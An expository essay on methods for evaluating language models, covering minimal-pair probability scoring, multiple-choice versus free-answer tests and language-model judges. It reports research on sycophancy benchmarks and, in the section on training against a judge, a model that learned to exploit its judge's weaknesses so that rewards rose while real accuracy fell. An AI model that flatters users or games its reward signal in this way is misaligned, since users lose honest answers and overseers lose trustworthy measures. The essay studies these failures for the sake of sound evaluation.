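A language model gives every possible next word a probability, based on the words before it. Multiplying the probabilities of a sentence's words gives the probability of the whole sentence. *Targeted Syntactic Evaluation of Language Models* (Marvin and Linzen, 2018) used this to test grammar with *minimal pairs*, which are a grammatical and an ungrammatical sentence that differ in a single point, such as "The cats sleep" and "The cats sleeps". The model passes if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability.

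Suppose a model gives "The" a probability of 0.05, "cats" 0.001, "sleep" 0.02 and "sleeps" 0.001. The right sentence then has a probability of one in a million, and the wrong one has a probability of one in 20 million. Both numbers are tiny, but only their order matters. In practice, programs add logarithms instead of multiplying:

score(*X*) = Σ log *p*(*xᵢ* | the words before *xᵢ*).

The tester doesn't need a list of acceptable sentences, which would be endless. The tester also couldn't set a minimum probability for all grammatical sentences because, as Marvin and Linzen point out, there are infinitely many of them and their probabilities can't add up to more than 1.

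A rare but correct sentence can be less probable than a common mistake. *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?* (2025) offers an explanation of why comparing sentences within a minimal pair avoids this problem. A sentence's probability depends mainly on how likely anyone is to express its message or, if the sentence is ungrammatical, the message of the nearest grammatical one. In a true minimal pair, both sentences share the same message, so comparing their probabilities cancels out its effect.

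Marvin and Linzen compare whole sentences because some errors depend on two words. "No students have ever lived here" is correct and "Most students have ever lived here" is not. The sentences differ in their first word, but the error doesn't appear until "ever".

*BLiMP* (Warstadt, Parrish and colleagues, 2019) extended the method to 67 sets of 1,000 English sentence pairs each. The two sentences in a pair have the same length and differ in at most one vocabulary item, because length and word choice also affect probability. The generated sentences are sometimes odd, such as "Sam ran around some glaciers", but this does little harm when both versions are equally odd. The majority vote of human judges matched the intended answer for 96.4% of the pairs they saw, and individual judges agreed with it 88.6% of the time. GPT-2, the best model in the original study, scored 81.5%.

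These tests can reveal weaknesses that an overall measure misses. Marvin and Linzen cite a comparison of two models in which the one that was slightly better at predicting ordinary text made three times as many errors on difficult cases of subject–verb agreement.

For translation, the tester compares the scores of two translations of the same source sentence, usually after dividing each score by the translation's number of tokens so that a translation doesn't lose just because it is longer.

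### Preferring an answer and writing it

A model that prefers the right answer will not necessarily produce it, as *A Large-Scale Test Set for the Evaluation of Context-Aware Pronoun Translation* (2018) warns. The paper presents a set of English–German pairs with right and wrong pronouns. Comparing two translations shows only that the model gives one a higher probability than the other.

The table gives two examples with invented probabilities. The first uses the rule that units must stay unchanged.

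| Source | Right and wrong answers in the pair | Most probable translation | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| I ran 3 miles | "Meilen" (30%), "Meter" (1%) | "km" (60%), which is wrong | Pass |
| He was over the moon | "contentísimo" (1%), "sobre la luna" (2%) | "muy emocionado" (50%), which is right | Fail |

The first system passes although it would convert the unit. The second would write neither of the given translations, but it fails because it slightly prefers the literal one to a good one that it rarely uses.

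Something similar happens with real systems. *Escaping the sentence-level paradigm in machine translation* (2023) compares two English-to-German systems that scored about the same on a contrastive pronoun test but differently when they had to translate the sentences themselves. Their translation scores were nearly equal when the pronoun referred to something in the same sentence, but far apart when it referred to something in an earlier sentence.

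One possible reason is that the text before the pronoun differs. In a contrastive test, the model receives the human translation up to the pronoun and only has to rate the next words. When it translates, it has to continue from its own words, including any mistakes.

### Testing for mistakes that systems don't make

In *On the Limits of Minimal Pairs in Contrastive Evaluation*, Vamvas and Sennrich (2021) tested whether a model's preferences predict its outputs. They chose two mistakes that English-to-German systems almost never make, so a reliable test should find neither. One is replacing a noun with the vague word "Ding" (thing), as some German speakers do in conversation. The other is using the genitive case after a preposition that needs the dative, as in "seit des Tags" instead of "seit dem Tag" (since the day).

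For comparison, they added two mistakes that systems do make: dropping the prefix "un-", which turns "unexpectedly" into "expectedly", and leaving out a clause.

They tested a large translation system and a smaller *distilled* one, trained on the large system's translations instead of human ones. Each test had two versions. The right answer was a human translation in the first and a translation from one of four commercial systems in the second. In both, a program made the wrong answer by adding the mistake to the right one. The table shows how often each system preferred the right answer.

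| Mistake | Large system, human text | Large system, machine text | Distilled system, human text | Distilled system, machine text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vague noun | 99.1% | 99.9% | 94.7% | 98.7% |
| Wrong genitive | 95.4% | 99.9% | 91.2% | 99.6% |
| Dropped negation | 94.0% | 96.7% | 78.3% | 93.9% |
| Missing clause | 75.5% | 87.7% | 71.3% | 86.3% |

The distilled system chose the vague noun in 5.3% of pairs with human translations, but in only 1.3% with machine translations. Since the system hardly ever writes "Ding" in this way, nearly all of these failures are false alarms rather than signs of a real weakness. They resemble false rejections, except that the system produced no output to reject.

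Vamvas and Sennrich explain the difference by how far the pairs are from what the system would write. For each source sentence, they take the system's own translation *Ŷ* and subtract the score of whichever answer in the pair it prefers. The average over all *n* sentences is the *distributional discrepancy*:

(1/*n*) Σ [score(*Ŷ*) − max(score(right), score(wrong))].

For the distilled system and the vague nouns, this was 2.5 with human translations and 0.7 with machine translations. If the logarithms are natural, each token of the preferred human-based answer was typically about 12 times less probable than a token of the system's own translation (e^2.5 ≈ 12), while with machine translations it was about half as probable. The distilled system had never trained on human translations, so its ratings of them were less reliable.

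The researchers dropped a machine translation if it didn't share the relevant word with the human one, because a program then couldn't tell whether it was right. This may have removed the harder sentences, but it can't fully explain the higher accuracy. In the released test sets, the number of vague-noun pairs hardly changed (18,647 and 18,659), so dropped sentences can't explain that result. Missing-clause pairs fell from 1,104 to 1,025. Even if the distilled system had failed all 79 dropped pairs, removing them would have raised its accuracy by less than 6 points, and it rose by 15.

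The result for dropped negations is less certain, because only 180 of 408 pairs remained. The distilled system had already passed about 319 of the original pairs, so the remaining sentences could just be easy ones. The rise from 78.3% to 93.9% is therefore weaker evidence than the smaller rise for vague nouns.

Vamvas and Sennrich recommend machine-written pairs when the aim is to predict what a system will write. Human-written pairs are still useful for testing how it handles text it wouldn't have produced, for example when a client requires certain terms.

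### Many verbs instead of one pair

A test can also mislead because of its author's choice of words. In *Refining Targeted Syntactic Evaluation of Language Models*, Newman, Ang and colleagues (2021) replaced the single verb in each grammar test with about 1,000 verbs, each in its right and wrong form. Their example, simplified to allow only two verbs, is "The keys to the cabinet ___ on the table". The probabilities below are invented to fit their totals.

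| Verb | Right form | Wrong form | Prefers the right form? |
|---|---|---|---|
| be | are: 0.60 | is: 0.10 | Yes |
| exist | exist: 0.10 | exists: 0.20 | No |

A test that uses only "be" gives the model 100%. If both verbs count equally, it scores 50%. Newman and colleagues' other measure weights the forms by their probability. With *v*₊ for the right form of a verb and *v*₋ for the wrong one, it is

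Σ *P*(*v*₊) / Σ [*P*(*v*₊) + *P*(*v*₋)].

Here it gives 0.70/1.00 = 70%, which is the chance that a form picked at random, according to the model's probabilities, is right.

The equal score, like a macro pass rate, measures whether the model can apply the rule to any verb. The weighted score, like a plain pass rate, measures how often the model is likely to be right in practice. The scores differ because models do better on verbs they consider likely.

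The table shows the results for one version of BERT, a model that fills in missing words.

| Type of sentence | Original verbs | Large list, equal weights | Large list, weighted by probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple ("The author laughs") | 100% | 94% | 99% |
| Inside another clause ("The bankers knew the officer smiles") | 89% | 67% | 92% |
| Agreement pairs from *BLiMP* | 90% | 73% | 81% |

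In the second row, the original test overstated how well the model had learned the rule and slightly understated how often it would produce a correct verb. Newman and colleagues conclude that models are likely to produce correct verbs. That conclusion is fair for most of their sentence types, but on the *BLiMP* sentences nearly one verb in five would be wrong.

The weighted score also assumes that the system picks words at random according to their probabilities. For "The senators that the skater ___ are young", BERT gave "meets" 20%, "encounters" 5.7% and "sees" 5.7%. The wrong forms "meet", "encounter" and "see" got 4.8%, 2.3% and 1.9%. Each correct form is more probable than its wrong counterpart, yet picking among these six forms according to their probabilities would give a wrong form 22% of the time. A system that always used the most probable word would write "meets", which is correct.

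Many systems choose at random but exclude improbable words, which also helps. In one group of sentences with relative clauses, limiting the choice to the most probable 60% of the distribution raised the weighted score from 91% to 97%.

Neither score counts words that fit both singular and plural subjects, such as "met" and "saw". Both would therefore rate a model that mostly used the past tense on the few present-tense verbs it predicted. The gender tests are similarly limited to the words they can find in the output.

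### Sets of true and false answers

The same kind of calculation works for whole answers. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021), in *TruthfulQA*, wrote 817 questions that tempt people or models to repeat common misconceptions, and stored several true and several false answers to each. Their main test has the model write an answer, which people then judge. In an additional test, the model writes nothing and its score is the share of probability that goes to the true answers:

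Σ *P*(true answers) / Σ *P*(all stored answers).

One question is what happens if you smash a mirror. Suppose a model assigns probabilities of 0.004 and 0.002 to two true answers about broken glass, and 0.010 to a false one about seven years of bad luck. Its score is 0.006/0.016 = 37.5%. If the tester adds another wording of a true answer, also with probability 0.004, the score rises to 0.010/0.020 = 50%, although the model's beliefs and behaviour are unchanged.

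Adding a wording to the given answers changes every model's score by an amount that depends on the probability the model assigns to it, whereas adding one to a list used to check outputs matters only if some output contains it. The score is useful for comparing models on the same answers, but it isn't the percentage of questions that a model would answer truthfully.

In the original study, both tests gave the same main result. The largest model in one family was less truthful than a much smaller one, by 17% when people judged written answers and by about 12% on the probability test. But a written answer can avoid the question, and Lin and colleagues count "No comment" as truthful.

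Another version of the test has one true answer and four or five false ones. Testers originally compared probabilities here too, but later it became common to show a model all the options and ask it to pick one. Evans, Chua and Lin (2025), in *New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA*, explain why this causes trouble. Many stored answers are paraphrases of one another, which makes it easier to recognise a written answer but can make the true option stand out as the odd one out. (By TurnTrout's (2025) estimate in *Gaming TruthfulQA*, simple rules could pick the true answer 79.6% of the time without the question.)

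Evans and colleagues now recommend one true and one false answer of similar length and form, with the false answer expressing the misconception being tested. Nearly all the models they tried scored higher on this version than on the old one, which they take as a sign that the extra options hadn't been helping. This is weak evidence, because random guessing scores 50% with two options and 17 to 20% with five or six. The old and new scores correlate strongly, which is better evidence that earlier comparisons between models still hold.

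### When the wording decides

Even without such clues, a model can choose the wrong option because the wording of the right one is unfamiliar. *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (Janeiro, Videau and colleagues, 2026) tested this by training one model on English documents and another on Spanish translations of them, so the two should have had roughly the same knowledge.

On ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, the smallest English model scored 71.6% and the Spanish one 66.3% when the program took each model's most probable option as its answer. When the models had to write the answer themselves, they scored 33.1% and 33.2%. That comparison is less conclusive because the program required an exact match and probably rejected many correct answers from both models.

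In a second, more convincing experiment, Janeiro and colleagues kept the wrong options unchanged and replaced each correct option with the paraphrase to which the English model assigned the highest probability. Accuracy rose by about 8 points for the smallest model and 14 for two larger ones, which were tested on harder questions from the same source. Rewording only the wrong options lowered accuracy by 12 or 13 points. Models generally preferred short, standard terms, for example "Streak test" rather than "Drag an edge of the mineral across a tile".

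Their solution, ParaEval, has another language model write five paraphrases of every option. Each option's score is that of its most probable wording:

score(option) = max log *P*(wording | question).

The option with the highest score is the model's choice. Taking the maximum over an option's wordings avoids the problem in the mirror example, because a second wording raises the score only if the model assigns it a higher probability than the first. The wrong options need paraphrases too, because otherwise the right answer would have six chances to get the highest score and each wrong answer would have only one.

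With worked examples in the prompt, ParaEval reduced the smallest models' gap on ARC-Easy from 2.3 points under ordinary scoring to 0.3. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, the gap fell from 2.7 points to 0.5. On one test of common sense, both models scored lower with ParaEval, which suggests that awkward wording had made some wrong options easy to reject.

ParaEval's success depends partly on the assumption that the models know the same things. A translation can lose information, so some of the original gap could be real. When the small models wrote answers to TriviaQA questions, the English model was still 4.4 points ahead after the researchers added more accepted answers.

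### Choosing between behaviours

Safety researchers use forced choices to test how AI systems behave. In 2022, Perez and colleagues at Anthropic released a large collection of such tests, generated with the help of language models. Some test *sycophancy*, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear. In these tests, a person states a strong opinion and asks for the model's view, and one of the answer choices agrees with the person.

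*Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure* (2026) compares the probabilities of two given answers instead of asking the model to choose one. For each prompt, the researchers wrote one sycophantic answer and one that disagrees or refuses, then checked which had the higher average log-probability per token. They avoided free-form answers because models often write broken sentences in languages with little training data, which makes their behaviour hard to judge.

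This is a sensible reason, but the paper goes too far in claiming that the comparison completely separates safety from fluency. A model can still prefer an answer because its wording is more familiar, and dividing by length doesn't prevent this. When Janeiro and colleagues divided by the number of tokens, the gap between their English and Spanish models grew from 5.3 to 8.0 points. Handwritten answers in a language that the model writes badly are also likely to be far from anything it would write, and Vamvas and Sennrich found the most false alarms in that situation.

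*Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) gave five models 70 sycophancy questions from Anthropic's collection, both with and without the answer options. The table shows how often the models avoided sycophancy.

| Model | Choosing an option | Writing freely |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 57.1% | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 42.1% | 75.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 32.1% | 48.6% |
| Mistral Large 2 | 22.1% | 53.6% |
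| Llama 4 Maverick | 15.0% | 29.3% |
| All five | 33.7% | 53.3% |

GPT-5.2 scored highest with answer options, and Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest without them. Seventy questions are too few to rank similar models, but removing the options changed these two models' scores by amounts that differ by 30 points, which is unlikely to be chance.

Gringras suggests that seeing the sycophantic answer may make models more likely to choose it. But the scoring also changed, from a language model judging free answers to a program reading the chosen option, so a lenient judge could account for part of the increase. The judge would have to be much more lenient towards Claude Opus 4.6 than towards GPT-5.2 to explain the new order.

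Options had the opposite effect on MMLU, where the models scored 85.4% with them and 76.2% without. This makes sense if options help a model recall a fact but also make it more likely to agree with someone. A tester therefore can't assume that a forced choice will shift scores in the same direction on every test.

### The same questions with and without options

The evidence mostly shows that models score higher on factual questions when they are given options. In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested six chatbots with web search on questions about BBC stories published the same day, in six languages. On 6 April 2026, they asked each question twice, once with five options and once without, which gave 850 pairs of answers. The chatbots were right 86.9% of the time with options and 70.2% to 71.1% of the time without them, depending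 on which of three judge models marked the answers.

Lucky guesses explain only a small part of this gap. If a chatbot knows a share *k* of the answers and picks one of the five options at random for the rest, its score is *k* + (1 − *k*)/5. For a score of 86.9%, *k* is 83.6%, so guessing adds about 3 points and leaves roughly 13 unexplained. The options may help a chatbot rule out wrong answers or see which detail the question is about. *LLMs May Perform MCQA by Selecting the Least Incorrect Option* (2025) also suggests that a model may choose an option only because the others look worse.

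All three judges ranked the chatbots in the same order as the multiple-choice test did. Without the options, the score fell by 22 points for GPT-4o mini, the weakest chatbot, but by only 11 for Gemini 3 Pro. The options had therefore made GPT-4o mini look closer to the strong chatbots than it was. One day's questions are limited evidence, but they support using multiple choice to rank chatbots on news questions, not to estimate how often users will get a correct answer.

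Similar rankings can also hide disagreement about individual questions. *LongAudioSpan* (2026), a test of how well models understand long recordings, compares the two formats for five commercial models:

| | Free answer right | Free answer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Right option chosen** | 21% | 19% |
| **Wrong option chosen** | 6% | 15% |

The other 39% of free answers were partly right. The formats gave different results in 25 of the 61 clear cases (41%). In most of these, the model chose the correct option but couldn't give the answer in its own words. In some, it wrote the correct answer but chose a wrong option. On one question, all five models wrote the right answer when they had no options, but four of them chose a more dramatic wrong answer when given options.

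For questions about values, even the direction of the effect is disputed. *GYROval* (2026), a test of cultural values, cites one study in which models' choices looked nearly random after correction for the order and labels of the options, and another in which cultural differences became stronger when models could answer freely. It also mentions a small check in which five of GPT-4's six free answers took neither side, which a forced choice would not have allowed.

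A high probability for the right answer can also reflect the model's training text. *Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can answer like English-language writers from 1831 to 1930, using right answers from books and documents of the period. Among the open models scored by probability, one trained only on historical text did best. But when models had to write their own answers, those trained on historical text could not match commercial models.

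Underwood and colleagues then gave a model's low-scoring answers back to the same model as options in a multiple-choice question. Reasoning models usually identified their own answers as the weaker ones, even though they had failed to write anything better.

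## A language model as judge, with or without a list

Giving a model fixed answers to choose from makes grading easy, but a model that picks the right answer can't always write it. A tester can instead let the model answer freely and have a judge model decide whether the answer is correct. If judge models were reliable, testers might not need candidate sets.

### Three ways to use a judge

Suppose the question is when the American flag got its fiftieth star. The stored answer is "July 4, 1960" and the system answers "Independence Day, 1960". A judge without a reference gets only the question and the output, so it has to supply the date itself. A judge with a reference also gets the stored answer, so it only has to match Independence Day to July 4. In the third arrangement, a program first compares the output with the stored list and calls the judge only if nothing matches. It would call the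 judge for "Independence Day, 1960" but not for "July 4, 1960", which matches the stored answer.

Comparing an output with a reference is usually easier than solving the problem. But if a task asks for any network of points that contains a loop, a program can easily check for the loop, while comparing the output with one stored network would reject almost every correct answer.

### With and without the reference answer

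Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, compared judges with multiple choice. They first measured how much the options alone reveal about the answer, by training a small model, Qwen3-4B, to pick the right option without seeing the question. On new items, it scored 83% on the two-option version of TruthfulQA, where guessing gives 50%, and 41% on MMLU-Pro, a harder MMLU with up to ten options, where guessing gives about 10%. In one chemistry item, the right option, "0", was the only one of the ten without a unit.

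These figures show that the options contain clues, but they don't show that ordinary models use them. Without the special training, the same model scored only 23% on MMLU-Pro when it saw the options alone.

Chandak and colleagues then had another model, Qwen2.5-7B, answer the hardest problems in MATH, a collection of competition mathematics, and graded it in several ways. They compared each method's verdicts with those of the rule-based Math-Verify library, using a measure called Scott's π:

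π = (*P*ₒ − *P*ₑ)/(1 − *P*ₑ), where *P*ₑ = ((*p* + *q*)/2)² + (1 − (*p* + *q*)/2)².

*P*ₒ is the share of answers on which two graders agree, *P*ₑ is the agreement expected by chance, and *p* and *q* are the shares of answers that each grader passes. Perfect agreement gives a π of 1. If the system is right 70% of the time, a grader that passes every answer agrees with the truth 70% of the time, but its π is −0.18.

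| Grading method | π |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 as judge, with the reference answer | 0.98 |
| Qwen3-1.7B as judge, with the reference answer | 0.97 |
| DeepSeek-V3 as judge, without it | 0.72 |
| The tested model marks each option true or false separately | 0.43 |
| Ordinary multiple choice | 0.26 |
| The option to which the tested model gives the highest probability | 0.07 |

A tiny judge that was given the correct answer did far better than a judge about 400 times larger that wasn't. With about half of the answers correct, a π of 0.72 means that roughly one verdict in seven was wrong. Ordinary multiple choice gave the wrong verdict about one time in three, mostly because the model picked the right option for a problem it couldn't solve unaided.

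Marking the options separately gave an estimated accuracy of about 50%, close to the 52% from judging against the reference, even though its π was only 0.43. The estimates were close because this method wrongly accepted about as many answers as it wrongly rejected.

For questions with answers in ordinary language, two of the researchers graded outputs from four models by hand. Language models judging with the reference agreed with a human grader about as well as the two graders agreed with each other, and even Qwen3-4B came close. Judges without the reference did worse, and over 80% of the errors by the strongest of them came from accepting a wrong answer.

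The human graders in this study also compared each output with the reference, so the study tests whether a judge applies a reference as people do, not whether the reference is complete. Chandak and colleagues also kept only questions that both graders thought were specific and had a single correct answer. That left 493 of 800 questions from MMLU-Pro and 126 of 198 from GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Law, psychology and history lost the most questions.

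On the remaining questions, the ranking of 17 models changed when they had to write their answers instead of picking from multiple choices. GPT-4.1 nano, GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku moved up, while WizardLM 2 and R1-Distill-Llama-70B dropped. Scores on GPQA-Diamond fell by over 20%, and the best models got about 60%. Replacing one judge with another did not significantly change the ranking. In the test of chatbots on BBC news, free answers and multiple choice gave the same order, so the effect on rankings probably depends on which models are compared.

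### Correct answers that the reference lacks

The main argument for using a language model as judge is that it can accept correct answers nobody listed. This is largely true for new wordings of a listed answer but less so for different correct answers, because a judge that has to compare an output with a reference tends to reject answers that aren't in the reference.

Feng and colleagues measured this on 384 answers to trivia questions. People had checked each answer against the facts rather than against the stored answers. The table shows the average credit each method withheld from correct answers and the average credit it gave to wrong ones.

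| Grading method | Credit withheld from correct answers | Credit given to wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 82% | 1% |
| Search for a stored answer in the output | 28% | 6% |
| Yes-or-no judge with the stored answers | 20% | 3% |
| FactForm | 8% | 7% |

The yes-or-no judge was much better than exact match, but it still rejected a fifth of the correct answers. Two other judges, which gave partial credit, withheld 16 to 17% of the credit for correct answers.

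FactForm, Feng and colleagues' own method, accepts an answer that matches a reference unless the answer also contains a serious factual error. For other answers, it uses a short note of facts from Wikipedia. The program searches for these facts using only the question, so a wrong answer can't bias the search towards evidence that supports it. If the note isn't enough to decide, the judge relies on its own knowledge.

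Nearly all of FactForm's advantage came from answers that the dataset's reference-based labels marked as wrong. The yes-or-no judge was more accurate on answers marked as correct. A judge that looks up facts is therefore most useful when the stored answers are incomplete or out of date, and a tester with a good list gains little from it.

Official answers can have gaps too. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a study of legal question answering, people accepted 72.0% of GPT-4o's answers, and a judge given the official answers accepted 62.1%. The judge agreed with people 88.3% of the time, but it rejected 15% of the correct answers (10.8/72.0) and accepted 3% of the wrong ones (0.9/28.0). Some of the rejected answers were consistent with the facts but less specific than the official ones.

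A judge is less accurate with a wrong reference than with no reference. *Curse of Knowledge* (2025) found that adding references raised the accuracy of three judges by 2.7 to 4.7 points, but that deliberately flawed references lowered it.

### Checking the list first

Calling the judge only after the list has failed to match can reduce false rejections, but it can't reduce false acceptances. Let *r* and *a* be the list's false rejection and false acceptance rates. Of the outputs that reach the judge, suppose it rejects a share *s* of the correct ones and accepts a share *b* of the wrong ones. The combined rates are

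false rejection = *rs*, false acceptance = *a* + (1 − *a*)*b*.

In the earlier example with 900 correct and 100 wrong translations, the list rejected 45 correct ones and accepted 2 wrong ones. The judge would receive the translations the list rejected, which are those 45 correct ones and 98 wrong ones. If it accepts 36 of the 45 and 10 of the 98, false rejection falls from 5% to 1%, and false acceptance rises from 2% to 12%. The measured pass rate rises from 85.7% to 90.3%, close to the true 90%.

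The judge doesn't check outputs that the list accepts, so it can't catch a wrong translation that passes because "mit" contains "mi". The matcher therefore has to be strict, so this design suits mathematics, where rule-based checkers rarely accept a wrong answer but reject about 14% of correct ones.

The judge also gets only the difficult cases, so its accuracy on all answers is a poor predictor of its accuracy on these. Huang and colleagues gave a small general-purpose model the answers that a rule-based checker had not accepted. The model accepted only 49% of the correct ones, and only 68% of the answers it accepted were correct. Even so, the rules and judge together accepted about 3 percentage points more of all correct answers than the rules alone, and more than 98% of the answers they accepted were correct.

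They then used the combination to train a 7-billion-parameter model. It averaged 57.3% on six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 55.0% after training with the rules alone, and training took about a quarter longer.

Xu and colleagues found that 38.5% of the answers their rule-based checker had rejected were correct, so they built a dedicated judge, TinyV. They counted a rejected answer as correct only if two large models both accepted it. People checked 200 of these answers and found one mistake. Xu and colleagues trained TinyV, which has 1.5 billion parameters, on such labels and artificial examples. It takes the question, the reference and the rejected answer, and outputs "True" or "False". A version that reasoned before answering was too slow.

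TinyV added 6% to the training time. It also raised the average score of a second Qwen model, which specialises in mathematics, from 57.2% to 60.0%. The largest gain, 6 points, was again on the benchmark with hard-to-check answers. Xu and colleagues chose training problems on which the rule-based checker had rejected correct answers, so the gains would probably be smaller on ordinary problems.

### When a model trains against the judge

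A more accurate judge isn't always a better one to train with. After Huang and colleagues fine-tuned their small judge, it recognised 62% of the correct answers that the rules had missed, up from 49%, and accepted fewer wrong answers. But when they used it to train another model, that model learned late in training to exploit the judge's weaknesses. Rewards rose sharply while the share of answers that GPT-4o judged correct fell. The best result before the collapse was 55.6%, barely better than with the rules alone.

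Every judge that wrote out its reasoning before the verdict could be manipulated in some way, though larger models were less vulnerable. Judges trained to give a verdict directly resisted manipulation much better. One of these checked answers for a whole training run, and its rewards stayed close to GPT-4o's assessment throughout. Fine-tuning doesn't necessarily make a judge fail in training. TinyV is also fine-tuned, and the model trained with it stayed ahead for almost the whole run.

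The risk is much smaller in a test of finished systems, because they don't learn from the verdicts. It grows again if developers repeatedly adjust a system to raise its score. In either case, a tester can watch for it by having people or a different judge regularly check a sample of newly accepted answers.

### Putting the list in the prompt

A judge can also use a whole list of accepted answers. Kashani Motlagh, Gwinnup and colleagues (2026), in *Return or Revise?*, studied when a system should revise its first answer after looking up evidence. They had Llama 3.3 70B judge answers to 25,870 questions. Its prompt contains the question, all the accepted aliases and the answer to be judged. The judge has to decide whether the answer means the same as one of the aliases, and returns four fields:

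- a verdict, which is "equivalent", "not equivalent", "ambiguous" or "invalid"
- a confidence value
- the alias that the answer matched
- notes

An ambiguous or invalid verdict counts as a fail. On a sample of 480 questions, the judge agreed with a human annotator on 93% of first answers and 92% of revised ones.

The alias field helps a person check the judge's verdict. If the judge accepts "Independence Day, 1960" and names "July 4, 1960" as the match, a reader can see why. But this is weaker evidence than a plain text match, which shows exactly what the program found. The requested format also puts the verdict before the alias, so the judge may pick an alias to fit a decision it has already made. Asking for the alias first might help, and a program can at least confirm that the alias is on the list.

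Even when the judge has a list of accepted answers, the rest of the prompt determines what counts as correct. Kashani Motlagh and colleagues tell the judge to reject answers that are broader or narrower than those on the list. Chandak and colleagues accept a more specific answer, so "Labrador" passes when the reference is "dog". The same list would give different scores under the two prompts.

Chandak and colleagues' prompt also accepts numbers that differ from the reference by less than 1%. Taken literally, it would accept 1990 for an event in 1980, a difference of only 0.5%. A sensible judge might ignore the rule in that case, but then the prompt would no longer describe what the judge does. With a list, the tester would store "1980".

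### Repeatability and cost

A program that searches for listed strings gives the same verdict on the same output every time. A language model judge is nearly as consistent. When Feng and colleagues ran their yes-or-no judge twice, about 18 in 1,000 verdicts changed. Another of their judges could answer "cannot judge", and that verdict was among the least stable. Most of the answers that received it were correct, so leaving them out would bias the score.

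Changing the judge affects scores more than running the same judge again. Kashani Motlagh and colleagues regraded their answers with GPT-OSS-120B, which agreed with the first judge on about 96.5% of answers but accepted 2.4 to 2.6 percentage points fewer. The differences they wanted to measure were often smaller than that. For example, deciding case by case whether to revise gained 1.1 to 1.3 points. That gain remained under the second judge because it was stricter with every set of answers. But if one system's score came from last year's judge and another's from this year's, the comparison could easily be wrong.

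The effect can be larger for open-ended work. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) had 12 judges score the same 977 essays three times each. Differences in severity between judges accounted for 16.7% of the variation in total scores. A company that hosts a model can also change it without notice. Kashani Motlagh and colleagues avoided this by running a fixed version on their own machines, which any tester with suitable hardware can do.

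Cost used to be a strong argument for lists, and it discouraged Ferrando and colleagues from using a judge for idioms. By Feng and colleagues' figures, a judge with a reference now costs about $0.0008 per answer, or 80 cents for a test of 1,000 items, while FactForm costs $3.40. Few testers would choose a list to save so little. There is more reason to use one in training, because one of Xu and colleagues' runs needed 480,000 verdicts (5,000 problems, eight answers to each, 12 passes), and a slow judge delays every step.

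A tester can get much of a list's repeatability by saving the judge's verdicts. When a term differs from the glossary, *TermJudge* asks separately whether the translation is wrong in itself and whether the change of wording is justified at that point in the document. The first answer doesn't depend on the position, so the program can reuse it wherever the same translation appears. If a person confirms these answers and the tester adds the correct forms to the list, the tester will need the judge less with each new system.

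### Judging one property and nothing else

In a single-property test, the judge has to assess only the tested property. "Ich schlief 3 Meilen" (I slept 3 miles) should pass a test of units, but a judge given the whole sentence may mark it wrong because the verb is absurd. A search for "Meilen" avoids this mistake because it checks only the unit.

Several studies suggest that judge models have trouble scoring one quality separately from others. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025), a review of research on judge models, reports that they often confuse separate qualities, such as fluency and relevance, and use a different definition of a criterion from the one in the prompt. *Curse of Knowledge* found that judges tend to give similar scores on every criterion, even when an output is clearly weaker on some.

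Psychologists call this a halo effect when human raters do it. *LLM Judges as Raters* measured it as the correlation that remained between scores on different criteria after adjustment. This correlation averaged 0.26 across the 12 judges and ranged from 0.15 to 0.49. On two other sets of essays, no judge showed a stronger halo effect than the worse of the two human raters. These studies concern essays and other open-ended writing, where the criteria overlap. The effect may be smaller for units, which are easier to separate from the rest of a sentence.

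Even a modest effect would distort a comparison. Suppose two systems both translate 95% of units correctly, but A makes some other mistake in 10% of its sentences and B in 40%. If the judge wrongly fails a quarter of the correct units in sentences with another mistake, it wrongly fails 2.5% of A's correct units and 10% of B's. A then scores 92.6% and B scores 85.5%. The systems are equally good at the skill being tested, but their scores differ by about 7 points because the test partly measures overall quality.

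A common precaution is to ask about each criterion in a separate prompt, as *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) did in its main experiments. This keeps one verdict from influencing another, but each prompt still includes the other mistakes in the sentence. It would be safer to have the model only copy out the words that translate "3 miles" and have a program compare them with the list. This would handle unexpected word order while still using the list to determine what is correct.

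The list also specifies which rule the judge should apply. Whether "4,8 km" is an acceptable translation of "3 miles" depends on the specification, not the source sentence, so the prompt has to state the rule or include the list. For overall translation quality, a reference seems to add little, because the source sentence contains most of the information the judge needs. Merx and colleagues found that giving their judge a reference as well as the source changed its agreement with people by less than 0.07.

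The judge needs the source as well. *Source-Free MT Evaluation Is Not MT Evaluation* (2026) cites evidence that judges often fail when only the source shows which of two translations is better. A wrong unit can be such a case, since "Ich lief 3 km" is a good German sentence even if the source gives a different unit.

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, propose two conditions for checking a judge. The judge's verdict should stay the same after an edit that leaves the tested property alone, and should change after a small edit that alters that property. They warn that agreement with human labels doesn't show that a judge meets these conditions, because a program using only surface features reproduced 55 to 67% of the labels in five public collections.

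To test a judge that should check only the unit, a tester could take 100 correct translations and make two copies of each, one with a wrong verb and one with a wrong unit. A good judge passes all the copies with a wrong verb and fails all those with a wrong unit. A judge that fails 20 of the copies with a wrong verb is wrongly rejecting a fifth of the correct units when the verb is wrong.
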